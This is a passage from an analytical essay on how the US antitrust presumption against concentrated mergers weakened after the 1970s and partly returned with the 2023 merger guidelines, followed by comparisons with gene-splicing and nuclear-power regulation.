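The Justice Department changed its merger policy next. Its 1982 guidelines introduced what Salop calls quasi-safe harbors, ranges of concentration in which the department would presume that a merger did no harm. Above those ranges, it still presumed harm. The Philadelphia merger would have triggered that presumption, but one like *Von's* would not have. Under the 1968 guidelines, the department would have opposed some mergers that raised the HHI by only about 32 points.

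By 1990 the Supreme Court had largely left merger law to the lower courts. That year, in *Baker Hughes*, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the government and made the presumption easier to rebut. It held that the "clearly showing" test of *Philadelphia National Bank* overstated the companies' burden, since the Supreme Court had lightened that burden in later cases. Merging firms now only had to show that market shares inaccurately predicted the merger's effect. The government kept the burden of persuasion throughout.

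The judges still gave weight to concentration, adopting a sliding scale on which a stronger initial case requires a stronger rebuttal. But they also described concentration as simply "a convenient starting point" for a broader inquiry. Salop objects that this is literally inaccurate, because only concentration triggers the presumption. A lower court had changed how the presumption worked, although the Supreme Court had not overruled the case that created it.

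### Did better evidence cause the change?

Salop thinks advances in economics probably caused the retreat. The early studies of profits had failed to control for other influences on them, and experience with actual mergers led the agencies to conclude more often that higher concentration would do no harm. If he is right, the law should have weakened about as much as the evidence did.

This fits the strictest decisions well. No later research justified a decision like *Von's*, and Demsetz had given a good reason to distrust the profit studies. It is harder to explain why courts kept weakening the presumption after economists had found better evidence for it.

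That evidence came from prices. In the example above, the efficient leader's industry has the same price as the fragmented one, while the colluders charge $2 more. Economists can therefore avoid much of the ambiguity Demsetz identified by comparing prices across concentrated and unconcentrated markets for the same product. Richard Schmalensee reviewed such studies in 1989 and concluded that prices are higher where sellers are more concentrated. The appeals court decided *Baker Hughes* the following year.

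Some of the studies define markets badly, and high costs rather than concentration could explain high prices in some places. Craig Newmark raised the cost objection in 2004 about a study of office-supply stores, which the FTC had used to stop Staples from buying a competitor. Salop replies that the companies' own documents showed no important hidden cost differences except in one city. High prices also attract new stores, which lowers concentration where prices are high, so the studies may understate concentration's effect on prices.

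Salop describes the surviving relationship as positive but weak, and he thinks it supports a moderate, rebuttable presumption. *Baker Hughes* can be read as adopting roughly that presumption. On this reading, the courts ended up close to the right presumption, but the timing suggests that something besides new data also influenced them. Salop compares the history of economics with the history of law, which cannot rule out a common cause of the changes in both.

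### Did organized persuasion change judges' minds?

In 1976 Henry Manne, a law professor, founded an economics course for federal judges. The Manne Economics Institute paid for judges to stay at a beachside hotel while they spent about two weeks studying prices, property rights, monopoly and regulation. The lecturers included Demsetz, Milton Friedman and, for balance, liberals such as Paul Samuelson. George Priest, who taught there regularly, recalled that the liberals got topics where they could do little harm to the message. By 1990, 40 percent of federal judges had attended.

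In *Ideas Have Consequences*, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024) used the course to measure whether such teaching changes decisions. Judges who choose to study economics may already be changing their views, so a simple comparison with judges who did not attend would mislead. But the course was open to all federal judges, first come, first served. From 1977 until the late 1980s it had more applicants than places, so the exact year a judge attended depended partly on luck.

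The study compared each judge's decisions before and after the course with those of colleagues who attended in other years, and left out judges who never attended. Courts generally assign cases at random, so judges on the same court in the same year should face similar cases. The data included about 200,000 appeals court cases from 1970 to 2005.

After the course, the vocabulary of judges' opinions moved closer to that of law and economics, by about 0.3 standard deviations over the next few years and by about half a standard deviation in the period before 1987. The judges' use of statistical language did not increase and may have fallen. They seem to have learned a way of reasoning about markets more than a habit of examining data, which counts somewhat against the idea that better evidence persuaded them.

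Attendance also raised the probability that judges voted against federal labor and environmental agencies by 16 to 17 percentage points. Some versions of this analysis show the judges' votes already shifting in the three years before they attended, so luck may not fully explain when they attended. The design also measures mainly short-run effects, because the judges they were compared with eventually took the course too.

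For antitrust, the results are much weaker. The main short-run estimate is an increase of 1.3 percentage points in votes against the party making an antitrust claim, with a standard error of 15.4 points, based on 313 votes. The 95 percent confidence interval extends about 30 points in either direction, so it includes no effect and large effects in both directions. Estimates over a longer period, with 623 votes, are all positive but mostly imprecise. In an earlier abstract, Ash and colleagues reported that judges who attended favored laxer antitrust enforcement, but the abstract of the article published in 2026 omits that claim.

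There is good evidence that the course changed how judges wrote and voted about regulation, but hardly any direct evidence that it weakened the antitrust presumption. Ash and colleagues roughly estimate how much the course mattered overall. If attendance raised conservative voting in economic cases by 5 points, and 40 percent of appeals judges attended, the course accounts for 2 points, or about a tenth, of the total rise of about 20 points. The 5-point figure is uncertain, with a standard error of 7 points.

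The course also started too late to explain *General Dynamics*. It might have influenced *Baker Hughes*, since Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who sat on that panel before joining the Supreme Court, attended the course and praised it. One panel is weak evidence, however, and persuasion also spread in ways this design cannot measure, including through law schools, clerks and books like Bork's.

### Did business buy the change?

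Large companies had an interest in weaker merger law because merging firms may gain a great deal from a harmful merger. Each consumer loses little from one and so has little reason to lobby against it.

Manne's fundraising is the most direct evidence that companies acted on this interest. He recalled writing to eleven major corporations about the course and relating it "heavily to antitrust". Ash and colleagues report that ten sent $10,000 each within a few weeks, and the eleventh soon followed. The donations show what the companies wanted from the course but, given the antitrust estimates above, do not show that they got it.

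In *The Political Economy of the Decline of Antitrust Enforcement in the United States* (2022), Filippo Lancieri, Eric Posner and Luigi Zingales found little evidence that voters or elected politicians had asked for weaker enforcement. Regulators and judges carried out the change, and few of them had expressed doubts about antitrust at their confirmation hearings. On this account, academic ideas mattered mainly where they suited big business, which appears to have used its influence behind the scenes.

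Their evidence counts against the claim that the public knowingly chose weaker antitrust, though perhaps not conclusively, since Ronald Reagan criticized big antitrust cases while campaigning in 1980 and won. The evidence is less convincing on business influence, which they infer largely by eliminating other explanations. A nominee who owed something to business would be expected to say little about antitrust at a confirmation hearing, but so would one who had accepted the current economics and whom no senator asked about the subject.

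Business opposition to strict antitrust cannot by itself explain why policy changed, because that opposition had barely changed since the 1950s, when business did not get its way. Cheffins describes how the Eisenhower administration, which businessmen expected to be friendly, enforced merger law more aggressively than the Democrats before it. Companies may still have decided which academic ideas received money and attention once something else had made officials willing to listen.

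### Did events outside antitrust cause it?

Cheffins thinks two developments outside antitrust made officials more willing to listen. One was foreign competition. In the early 1960s Americans bought about 95 percent of their cars, steel, televisions and other consumer products from domestic producers. Imports rose from 8 percent of the goods Americans used in 1969 to 21.2 percent in 1979. A cartel of Detroit carmakers would by then have lost customers to Toyota and Volkswagen. Nicholas Katzenbach, attorney general in the 1960s, recalled in 1981 that people had wanted him to go after General Motors, and asked whether that wouldn't look ridiculous by then.

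The other cause was distrust of government. The share of Americans expressing anti-government views rose from 32 percent in 1964 to 67 percent in 1980, as the country went through Vietnam, Watergate and failed attempts to control inflation. *Time* argued in 1979 that a country struggling with inflation, unemployment and weak competitiveness should use antitrust to promote efficiency. The economist F. M. Scherer thought that hostility to government weakened antitrust more than the Chicago School's theories did.

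Distrust of regulation did not at first extend to antitrust. Presidents Gerald Ford and Jimmy Carter increased the Antitrust Division's budget and staff. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted to deregulate industries and strengthen antitrust at the same time, since competition would have to replace regulation. In 1979 Carter's antitrust commission recommended letting the government act against some monopolies without proving misconduct. Officials came to treat antitrust as another form of intrusive regulation only under Reagan. Charles Rule, who ran the Antitrust Division at the end of Reagan's presidency, called the earlier policy "know-nothing, attack-everything".

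Foreign competition is a better reason to classify fewer markets as concentrated than to weaken the presumption about concentrated markets. Suppose three American firms have 50, 30 and 20 percent of a market, for an HHI of 3,800. If imports take 21.2 percent and the American firms shrink in proportion, the HHI falls to between roughly 2,360 and 2,810, depending on how many foreign firms share the imports. The old rule would have accounted for this drop without any change. The rules also became more lenient for banks, grocers and hospitals, which face little pressure from imports.

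Cheffins relies on newspapers, speeches and officials' own explanations. These are good evidence of how people justified the change, and they show that concern about foreign competition reached well beyond the Chicago School and the Republican Party. But we can't tell from them what would have happened without imports or inflation. Officials who already wanted to relax merger policy had good reason to cite Japanese competition, whether or not it had influenced them.

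The causes probably differed from one step to the next. New justices seem the most likely explanation for *General Dynamics*, which came two years before Manne's course began and while enforcement was still getting stronger. In *GTE Sylvania* the Court cited the ideas that changed its mind. The administration that issued the 1982 guidelines distrusted regulation, worried about foreign competitors, and could draw on two decades of Chicago scholarship to justify what it wanted to do. *Baker Hughes* is the hardest to attribute, because by 1990 all of these factors had been influencing judges for years.

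## How much of the antitrust presumption came back?

The Justice Department has revised its 1968 merger guidelines several times, at first alone and later with the FTC. Applying different versions to the same mergers is the simplest way to measure how far the agencies weakened their presumption and how much of it they later restored.

The Department of Justice's *1968 Merger Guidelines* (1968) based the test for challenging a merger on market shares. Where the four largest firms held about 75 percent of a market or more, the department would ordinarily sue if a firm with 10 percent bought one with 2 percent. In less concentrated markets, the threshold for the smaller firm was 4 percent. The department's *1982 Merger Guidelines* (1982) introduced the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, and made the department likely to challenge mergers that added 100 points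 or more in a market above 1,800. In 1992 the department and the Federal Trade Commission reworded this as an explicit presumption.

In 2010 the Department of Justice and the FTC relaxed the presumption, limiting it to mergers that added more than 200 points in a market above 2,500. In December 2023 they restored the earlier thresholds of 100 points and 1,800, which appear in the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*. They also began to presume harm when a merger adds more than 100 points and creates a firm with over 30 percent of the market.

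| Merger | Rise in HHI | HHI afterwards | 1968 | 1982 | 2010 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five equal firms become four | 800 | 2,800 | Challenge | Challenge | Presumed harmful | Presumed harmful |
| Six equal firms become five | 556 | 2,222 | Challenge | Challenge | Scrutiny, no presumption | Presumed harmful |
| Philadelphia banks (19.8% and 14.6%) | 578 | Just over 2,000 | Challenge | Challenge | Scrutiny, no presumption | Presumed harmful |
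| Firms with 10% and 4% | 80 | Varies | Challenge | Unlikely up to 1,800, case by case above | No presumption | No presumption |
| *Von's* grocers (7.5% together) | At most 28 | Below 1,000 | Only if the market was becoming more concentrated | Challenge unlikely | No presumption | No presumption |

After the Philadelphia merger, the four largest banks' shares of loans alone would have contributed about 1,935 points to the HHI. The other banks, none with more than 9 percent, could have added at most 183 points, so the total would have been above 1,800 and well below 2,500 whatever the smaller banks' exact sizes.

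In 2023 the agencies restored roughly the presumption against mergers that take a market from six equal competitors to five. They did not restore the 1968 policy, under which an increase in concentration of about 32 points could be enough for a challenge. The agencies said they were returning to the 1982 thresholds. Sims and Blumenthal considered the 1982 policy only slightly more lenient than its predecessor in concentrated markets, though much more lenient elsewhere.

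Even the 1968 guidelines were milder than the case law. Donald Turner set their thresholds somewhat above the levels the Supreme Court had accepted because he worried that the law was stopping efficient mergers (Collins 2020, *Evolution of the Merger Guidelines*). The agency therefore began to retreat six years before the Court did in *General Dynamics*.

The 2023 policy also differs from the 1982 policy in ways the table does not show. In 1982 the department was more likely than not to challenge a merger that added over 100 points in a market between 1,000 and 1,800. The agencies now presume harm in that range only if the merged firm's share exceeds 30 percent. But they have stopped telling companies which mergers are probably harmless. *Considering Judicial Treatment Of The 2023 Merger Guidelines* (Quillian and Nabili, 2025) lists this among the most significant changes. A merger of firms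 with market shares of 10 and 4 percent does not trigger the presumption, but the companies no longer have written assurance that it will ordinarily pass.

### New models of exclusion

Economists first became concerned again about conduct other than mergers. Chicago School writers had argued that a monopolist could seldom profit by paying customers to sign exclusive contracts, because customers lose more from monopoly than the monopolist gains. From the 1980s on, economists reexamined such arguments with game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on other people's choices. In *Naked Exclusion* (1991), Eric Rasmusen, Mark Ramseyer and John Wiley showed that the Chicago argument can fail when a new competitor needs many customers to survive.

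Suppose a monopolist has three customers and earns an extra $7 from each because it has no competitor. Each customer would save $10 if a competitor entered, but the competitor needs at least two customers to cover its costs. Compensating all three would cost the monopolist $30, more than the $21 it would protect. But it can keep the competitor out by paying only two of them $10 each to sign exclusive contracts, which leaves it $1 ahead. The third customer loses the $10 saving and gets no compensation. If each customer expects the others to sign, the monopolist can pay even less, since one customer's refusal would not bring in the competitor.

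The result depends on the assumptions. If the competitor could survive with one customer, the monopolist would have to sign up all three, and the scheme would lose money. Models like this were a good reason to stop presuming that exclusive contracts are harmless, but not to start presuming that they do harm. To judge whether particular contracts are likely to do harm, a court needs evidence about entrants' costs and how many customers the contracts cover.

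The Supreme Court took a similar position in *Kodak* (1992). Independent repair companies had sued Kodak for refusing to sell them parts for its machines. Kodak argued that the case should end without a trial because it faced strong competition in selling machines and would lose sales if it overcharged for repairs. Six justices disagreed. Kodak was in effect asking them to presume from economic theory that its conduct was harmless, and they wanted evidence. They reasoned that customers who already owned an expensive copier might pay high repair prices rather than replace it, and that new buyers might struggle to estimate repair costs in advance.

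The federal appeals court in Washington went further in *Microsoft* (2001). Microsoft had used contracts and technical restrictions to keep computer makers and internet providers from promoting Netscape's browser. The browser was not an operating system, but programmers might eventually have written software for it instead of for Windows. Nobody could prove that this would have happened. The court held that the government didn't have to, as long as the exclusion was reasonably capable of contributing significantly to Microsoft's monopoly, because otherwise a monopolist could escape liability by eliminating competitors early.

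*Microsoft* eased the government's burden on the hardest question. But the government still had to prove monopoly power and harm to competition first, and the court threw out an order to split up the company. A trial judge relied on the same framework in August 2024 when he found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search.

### What happened to prices after mergers

The case for a presumption against mergers needed evidence that Bain's comparison of industries could not supply. A merger retrospective tracks prices before and after a merger and compares them with prices the merger should not have affected.

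Orley Ashenfelter and Daniel Hosken published an influential retrospective in 2010. They chose five mergers of consumer-goods companies, in products such as motor oil and breakfast cereal, that the agencies had allowed but that seemed near the limit of what they would allow. Prices rose after four of the five, mostly by 3 to 7 percent.

Nathan Miller and Matthew Weinberg (2017) studied the brewers Miller and Coors, which combined their American operations in 2008. Beer prices then rose abruptly, both at the combined company and at its main competitor, Anheuser-Busch. If the deal had only made Miller and Coors more efficient, it should have pressured Anheuser-Busch to cut its prices. The increase at both companies looks more like collusion, which benefits every seller even when there is no explicit agreement.

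John Kwoka, an economist at Northeastern University, collected the available retrospective studies of mergers. Prices rose after most of the nearly 50 mergers he examined closely, and the average change was an increase of about 7 percent. Michael Vita and David Osinski of the FTC replied that his sample was small and came from a few industries, and that he gave precise and imprecise estimates equal weight. They also objected to using the sample to judge merger enforcement as a whole, because economists tend to study mergers that already look suspicious.

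Vivek Bhattacharya, Gastón Illanes and David Stillerman (2023) reduced this selection problem by studying a comprehensive set of mergers in packaged consumer goods. On average, prices rose by only 1.5 percent and quantities fell by 2.3 percent, but the effects varied widely between mergers. The researchers estimated that the agencies challenged a merger only when they expected it to raise prices by more than about 8 or 9 percent. They also estimated that a modestly stricter policy would have stopped more harmful mergers without blocking many beneficial ones, though it might have greatly increased the agencies' workload.

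These findings are compatible. Kwoka's average is a poor guide to the typical merger, but a regulator setting a threshold needs to know about the mergers just inside it, which Ashenfelter and Hosken tried to study. The retrospectives are fairly good evidence that enforcement was too lenient at the margin, but they are not precise enough to show that the right HHI threshold is 1,800 rather than 2,500. When the agencies lowered the threshold, they cited "experience and evidence developed since" 2010 but did not identify that evidence.

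### Did market power rise across the economy?

The best-known evidence in the public debate was about the whole economy. Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger (2020) estimated markups, the amount by which prices exceed marginal cost, for publicly traded American companies. They found that the average markup rose from 21 percent in 1980 to 61 percent in 2016. The increase came mainly from companies that already had high markups, while the median company's markup barely changed.

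Marginal cost does not appear in company accounts, so they inferred it. Suppose that using 1 percent more of a variable input, such as materials, raises output by *θ* percent. For a company that minimizes its costs,

price / marginal cost = *θ* × (sales / spending on the variable input)

If *θ* is 0.85 and variable inputs cost $70 for every $100 of sales, the ratio is about 1.21, a markup of 21 percent. If they cost $53, the ratio is about 1.60, a markup of 60 percent. The estimated rise in markups therefore depends largely on how far variable costs fell relative to sales, and on which costs count as variable.

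James Traina (2018) objected that companies now spend relatively more on marketing and management, which De Loecker and colleagues mostly treated as overhead. Suppose a company's production costs fall from $70 to $53 per $100 of sales while its marketing costs rise from $15 to $32. Measured by production costs alone, its markup rises sharply, but its total costs are still $85. When Traina included these expenses, most of the increase in markups disappeared. His correction may go too far, since some of this spending is overhead that doesn't rise with each sale. Steve Bond and colleagues (2021) raised the more basic problem that researchers usually observe a company's revenue and not its physical output, and without data on output they may be unable to identify *θ* correctly.

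Even a real increase in markups might not come from weaker competition. David Autor and colleagues (2020) found evidence that sales had shifted toward highly productive "superstar" firms, which is Demsetz's explanation on a larger scale. Hendrik Döpper and colleagues estimated that markups on more than 100 types of consumer product rose by about a quarter between 2006 and 2019, mainly because costs fell while real prices rose only slightly. A company that keeps its cost savings instead of passing them on may have market power, but it did not necessarily get that power from a merger. The markup studies helped make competition a political issue, but merger retrospectives are much better evidence for a presumption about mergers.

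### How the threshold came down

Experts still disagreed about the presumption itself. Douglas Ginsburg, a federal appeals judge, and Joshua Wright, then an FTC commissioner, called in 2015 for abandoning it. Economists could by then estimate directly how much two companies competed with each other, and Ginsburg and Wright thought market structure was too poor a predictor to justify shifting a burden onto the merging companies. Hovenkamp and Shapiro defended the presumption, arguing that theory and merger studies support it and that companies are well placed to produce evidence about savings and the entry of new competitors. Shapiro had helped write the 2010 guidelines, which set the threshold at 2,500, so someone could support the presumption without believing that the threshold should be 1,800.

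Lina Khan wanted a larger change. In *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* (2017), she argued that judging competition by short-term prices misses how online platforms gain power. Investors may reward a platform for growing at a loss, and a platform that also sells its own goods can use data about the merchants who depend on it. She proposed presuming predation when a dominant platform prices below cost, and considered a near-ban on dominant platforms buying their suppliers or distributors. Chicago scholars had argued that predatory pricing rarely pays because the losses come first and the later profits are uncertain. Khan's paper does better at explaining how predatory pricing could pay than at showing how often it does.

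Khan became chair of the FTC in June 2021, and in July President Joe Biden encouraged the agencies to review their merger guidelines. The new guidelines included the lower HHI thresholds and several of the newer concerns. WilmerHale's *Here to Stay?* (2025) lists the entrenchment of dominant firms, series of small acquisitions, and competition for workers.

The agencies cited *Philadelphia National Bank* for the 30 percent test, where the Court said that a 30 percent share clearly threatened undue concentration. But that merger raised the HHI by nearly six times the minimum increase the agencies now require. The precedent therefore supports the test better for large mergers than for small ones, such as a firm with 29 percent of the market buying one with 2 percent, which would add 116 points.

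### What did not return

The government still bears the burden of persuasion, as it did under *Baker Hughes*. Werden (2024), a critic of the 2023 guidelines, notes that the case law requires the agencies to establish a "reasonable probability" of harm. Guidelines cannot change this, because they do not bind judges. Congress could shift the burden by statute. In 2021 Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would have made companies in certain large mergers prove their deals harmless, but it did not pass.

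The consumer welfare standard also survived. A critic in Reason's *Meet the New FTC* complained that the 2023 guidelines abandon the standard for an outdated reliance on market shares. The Congressional Research Service (2024) left open whether courts would follow the agencies in treating market structure as important in its own right. So far the courts have not needed to. In 2024 the FTC challenged the merger of the grocery chains Kroger and Albertsons, partly because it might reduce wages. The judge accepted that antitrust law protects workers but found too little evidence of harm to them. She blocked the merger because of the expected harm to shoppers.

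The consumer welfare standard lasted partly because of precedent. The Supreme Court adopted Bork's description of antitrust law as a "consumer welfare prescription" in 1979, and in *American Express* (2018) it made some cases harder to bring by requiring plaintiffs challenging a credit-card company's rules to show harm across both merchants and cardholders, since the company serves both. The standard also lasted because the new evidence fit within it. Retrospectives count a merger as harmful if buyers pay more, so they could strengthen a presumption within the standard but not bring back the policy of *Von's*, which protected small grocers even from competitors with lower prices.

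The basic fact that triggers the presumption has also become harder to prove. According to Collins, courts in the 1960s had no sound economic test for defining a market and generally accepted the government's definition. Since 1982 the agencies have asked whether a single company that controlled all the products in a proposed market could profitably raise prices, typically by 5 percent. If too many customers would switch to other products, the proposed market is too narrow. The test is a clear improvement, but it gives defendants more ways to dispute the market shares.

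The FTC lost its case against Meta over how to define the market. It had allowed Facebook, as Meta was then called, to buy Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, and sued in 2020 to undo both deals. Because it sued under monopolization law, it had to prove that Meta still had a monopoly. It claimed that Meta had one over apps for keeping up with friends and family. In November 2025, Judge James Boasberg ruled that Meta also competes with TikTok and YouTube. Posts from friends took up only 17 percent of the time Americans spent on Facebook and 7 percent of the time they spent on Instagram. When people could not use Meta's apps, many turned to TikTok and YouTube.

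Boasberg had to decide whether Meta had a monopoly in 2025, by which time TikTok had changed the market. His ruling therefore does not establish that the acquisitions were harmless when Facebook made them. TikTok's effect on the market gives some support to Easterbrook's view that competition erodes monopolies. The case also illustrates a drawback of waiting for proof, because by the time the FTC went to trial, nobody could observe what an independent Instagram would have become. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

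### The guidelines after 2024

Many lawyers expected the Trump administration to withdraw the 2023 merger guidelines, and Melissa Holyoak, a Republican FTC commissioner, had said she would consider it. On February 18, 2025, the FTC's new chairman told his staff that the guidelines would stay in force (Ferguson 2025, *Merger Guidelines*). Assefi (2025), in *Use of the 2023 Merger Guidelines*, told staff at the Justice Department's Antitrust Division the same.

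Ferguson publicly gave mainly institutional reasons for keeping the guidelines. He said in an FTC statement that rewriting guidelines is expensive and that "constant turnover undermines agency credibility". Such reasons make the return of the presumption more durable, since officials may keep a threshold they would not have chosen. But they are weak evidence that officials agree with the reasoning behind the presumption.

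The legal effect of the lower thresholds remains uncertain. Quillian and Nabili reviewed decisions up to October 2025 and found that every case in which a judge had cited the 2023 guidelines would also have met the 2010 thresholds. In the proposed merger of the handbag companies Tapestry and Capri, for example, the FTC's expert estimated that the HHI would rise by 1,499 points to 3,646. No court had decided a case like the merger from six equal firms to five, which would meet only the lower thresholds.

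Two more rulings followed, both about medical technology. In November 2025, the FTC failed to stop the investment firm GTCR from buying Surmodics, after the companies offered to sell part of the business to another supplier. In January 2026, the FTC won an injunction to stop Edwards Lifesciences from buying JenaValve. Both cases involved leading competitors in narrow fields, so they were not obvious tests of the lower thresholds.

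The agencies still use the 2023 merger guidelines. *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals* (Brown, 2026) reports that an FTC lawyer described them as helpful for mergers in the volatile AI industry. In February 2026 the agencies asked for comments on new guidance, but the inquiry concerned collaboration between competitors (Arnold & Porter, *Antitrust Agency Insights*, 2026). In September 2026, an article on a hospital sale in Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) still treated the 2023 guidelines as current.

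The FTC has kept the lower threshold for presuming that a merger is harmful, but enforcement has changed. ACT | The App Association's *M&A Review in the AI Era* (2026) reports that the FTC's new leaders have assured companies that they do not aim to deter all mergers. The agencies are again willing to settle cases, usually by requiring companies to sell parts of their business. Ferguson has also decided to challenge mergers only in federal court, a policy he was still defending in Law360's *FTC's Ferguson*. Previously, the FTC usually asked a federal judge for a temporary order and then tried the case before its own administrative judge. Mondaq's *Merger Enforcement Under Trump 2.0* explains that the FTC will now have to meet the higher standard for a permanent injunction.

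The FTC has also had trouble justifying demands for more information. In 2024 it expanded the form that companies must file before large mergers, and it expected the new version to take roughly three times as long to complete. A federal judge in Texas struck down the change in February 2026. According to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In U.S. Merger Enforcement* (2026), he noted that the FTC could not name one past illegal merger that the new form would have prevented. This is hard to prove, because a merger that escaped notice under the old form would probably not appear in the agency's records as illegal. An appeals court declined to suspend the ruling, so companies went back to the old form while the FTC's appeal continued.

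On the day of that ruling, Gail Slater, who headed the Antitrust Division, announced that she was leaving after reported conflicts with more senior officials. State officials and members of Congress were examining whether politics had influenced several of the department's merger decisions. Some states and private companies have begun bringing cases they think the federal agencies should have brought.

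## Do other technologies show the same sequence?

American officials and judges went from presuming that concentrated markets do harm to doubting it, and then partly back. If presumptions usually behave this way, a government that adopts one should expect to weaken it and later restore some of it. One history isn't enough to show that they do. Political scientists and others have proposed general theories of how policy changes, and the histories of gene splicing, nuclear power, genetically modified crops and the telephone network provide a rough check on those theories.

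### Four theories of policy change

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle", with the environment as his example. Experts worry about a problem before the public notices it. Then the public becomes alarmed, but optimistic that the government can solve the problem. People gradually realize what a solution would cost, and interest declines. Downs thought that a problem that had been through the cycle would still get more attention and effort than it did at the start. Evidence against his account would include public alarm that lasted for decades, or policy that fully returned to its starting point.

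*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) looked for this pattern in 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the American federal government created, replaced or abolished an organization. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In five areas, activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak than before it, so Peters and Hogwood called the cycle asymmetric. But the results varied by area. The yearly number of changes to welfare agencies was nearly twice as high after the 1960s peak as before it, while the number for transportation agencies fell from about 2.2 before the peak to 1.8 after it. A reorganization is also only a rough sign of what an agency assumes about a harm.

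Public attention to an issue can fade while opinion about it stays the same. According to Resources' *Environment an enduring concern*, Americans had largely stopped naming pollution among the country's biggest problems, but polls showed that they still supported environmental protection. A drop in news coverage is therefore poor evidence that a presumption has weakened.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed the theory of punctuated equilibrium, in which policy barely changes for long periods and then shifts in bursts. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), the proposal for their 1993 book, drew on eight American issues, including pesticides, smoking and nuclear power. Specialists run most policies out of public view. When a single interest dominates this arrangement, Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues call it a policy monopoly, and they think it depends on a favorable public image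 (*Essays on Policy Dynamics*, 2006). If critics establish a different image, other committees, courts and agencies get involved, and each change makes the next one easier. The newcomers may create institutions that remain after the public loses interest.

Baumgartner and colleagues use crime as their example. Press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings all rose together in the late 1960s. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. They admit that they can't tell which of the three trends was the primary cause. A presumption that shifted in small steps as data came in would be evidence against punctuated equilibrium, and so would a large shift while the same specialists stayed in charge. The theory also gives no reason to expect an old presumption to return, since the next burst of change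 could go in any direction.

Peter Hall based his theory of policy paradigms (1993) on British economic policy in the 1970s and 1980s. Officials often adjust the settings of a policy, such as an interest rate, and sometimes switch to a different instrument. Much more rarely, they change their goals and the ideas they use to interpret evidence, which Hall called a paradigm. Britain did this when it made controlling inflation, rather than employment, its priority. On Hall's account, failures build up that the old paradigm can't explain, until politicians and experts fight over who has authority on the subject. His theory would not easily explain a paradigm that officials abandoned without any notable failure or swapped at every change of government.

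David Collingridge's 1980 account of new technologies describes a dilemma more than a sequence. While a technology is new, a government can easily change how it develops but can't foresee its harms. By the time the harms are evident, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls advanced AI a classic case of this dilemma. A technology would be a counterexample if regulators had foreseen its harms, or had restricted it at little expense after everyone relied on it.

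### Gene splicing

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. In July 1974, although nobody had been hurt, Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists to postpone some of these experiments, including ones that would put genes from tumor viruses into bacteria. About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories used stricter containment for experiments thought to be more dangerous.

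The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biomedical research, issued guidelines along these lines in June 1976. They prohibited some experiments and assigned the rest to four levels of physical containment. Scientists who wanted an exception had to argue for it, so the guidelines set a full presumption of harm. Scientists had adopted this presumption for their own work on theoretical grounds.

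In 1977 Congress considered several bills that would have extended the NIH's rules on recombinant DNA research to private companies, but passed none of them. The NIH relaxed its guidelines in 1978 and several times afterward. By 1982 it had replaced the prohibitions with case-by-case review, and most routine work needed only modest precautions.

Better evidence explains much of this. Specialists in infectious disease met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 and concluded that such experiments could not turn the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* into an epidemic germ. Scientists at the NIH then put the DNA of a mouse tumor virus into bacteria and exposed mice to them. The DNA was far less infectious in this form than the virus itself. This was stronger evidence than a clean safety record, which the containment rules might have produced, because the researchers deliberately tried to cause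 the harm that people feared. Antitrust officials had no comparable test when they relaxed their presumption. But many of the scientists judging the evidence on *E. coli* wanted to do the experiments, and companies were hurrying to make insulin with the same technique.

Some restrictions came back for narrower kinds of work, while ordinary gene splicing stayed lightly regulated. In 1984 a federal judge blocked the outdoor release of bacteria designed to protect crops from frost, because the NIH had not properly assessed the environmental effects. In 2014 the government stopped funding certain experiments that could make influenza and coronaviruses more dangerous. It allowed funding again in 2017, then suspended it for dangerous work of this kind in May 2025.

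The 1974 letter fits punctuated equilibrium fairly well, but the NIH then relaxed its guidelines in small steps. This did not require a new paradigm, since the agency kept its goal of safe research and loosened the rules for pursuing it. As Collingridge would expect, the scientists acted in ignorance, and their first guess was too strict. But because the guidelines were easy to revise, the mistake caused perhaps a few years of delay.

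### Nuclear power

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, and the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated it. Baumgartner and Jones describe Americans as convinced in 1955 that atomic electricity would be "too cheap to meter", and equally convinced two decades later that it was dangerous. In 1974 Congress split up the commission and gave its regulatory work to a separate agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

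In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated that people nearby received, on average, less radiation than from a chest X-ray. It nevertheless stopped issuing operating licenses for most of a year, then imposed new requirements for control rooms, operator training and emergency plans. Utilities had already ordered few reactors since 1974, as electricity demand slowed and construction costs rose. The accident probably made this decline harder to reverse, along with the change in public opinion that Baumgartner and Jones date to the mid-1970s, but it can't have caused either because both began earlier.

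The formal burden of proof hardly changed over this period. A company that wanted a license always had to show that its reactor would be adequately safe. But the regulator changed how much proof it demanded and how long it took to decide. Most of this change isn't visible in the statute.

The ADVANCE Act of 2024, which passed the Senate by 88 votes to 2, required the NRC to rewrite its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that any dose of radiation, however small, raises the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. That model is a presumption of harm, and the NRC had refused to abandon it in 2021.

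No discovery about low doses between 2021 and 2025 was large enough to explain this. The expected benefits had grown, because governments wanted low-carbon electricity and data centers needed a lot of power. If the loss from a false negative stays at 4 while the loss from a false positive rises from 1 to 4, the decision rule's threshold for restriction rises from 0.2 to 0.5, so a regulator can drop a restriction without changing its mind about the danger.

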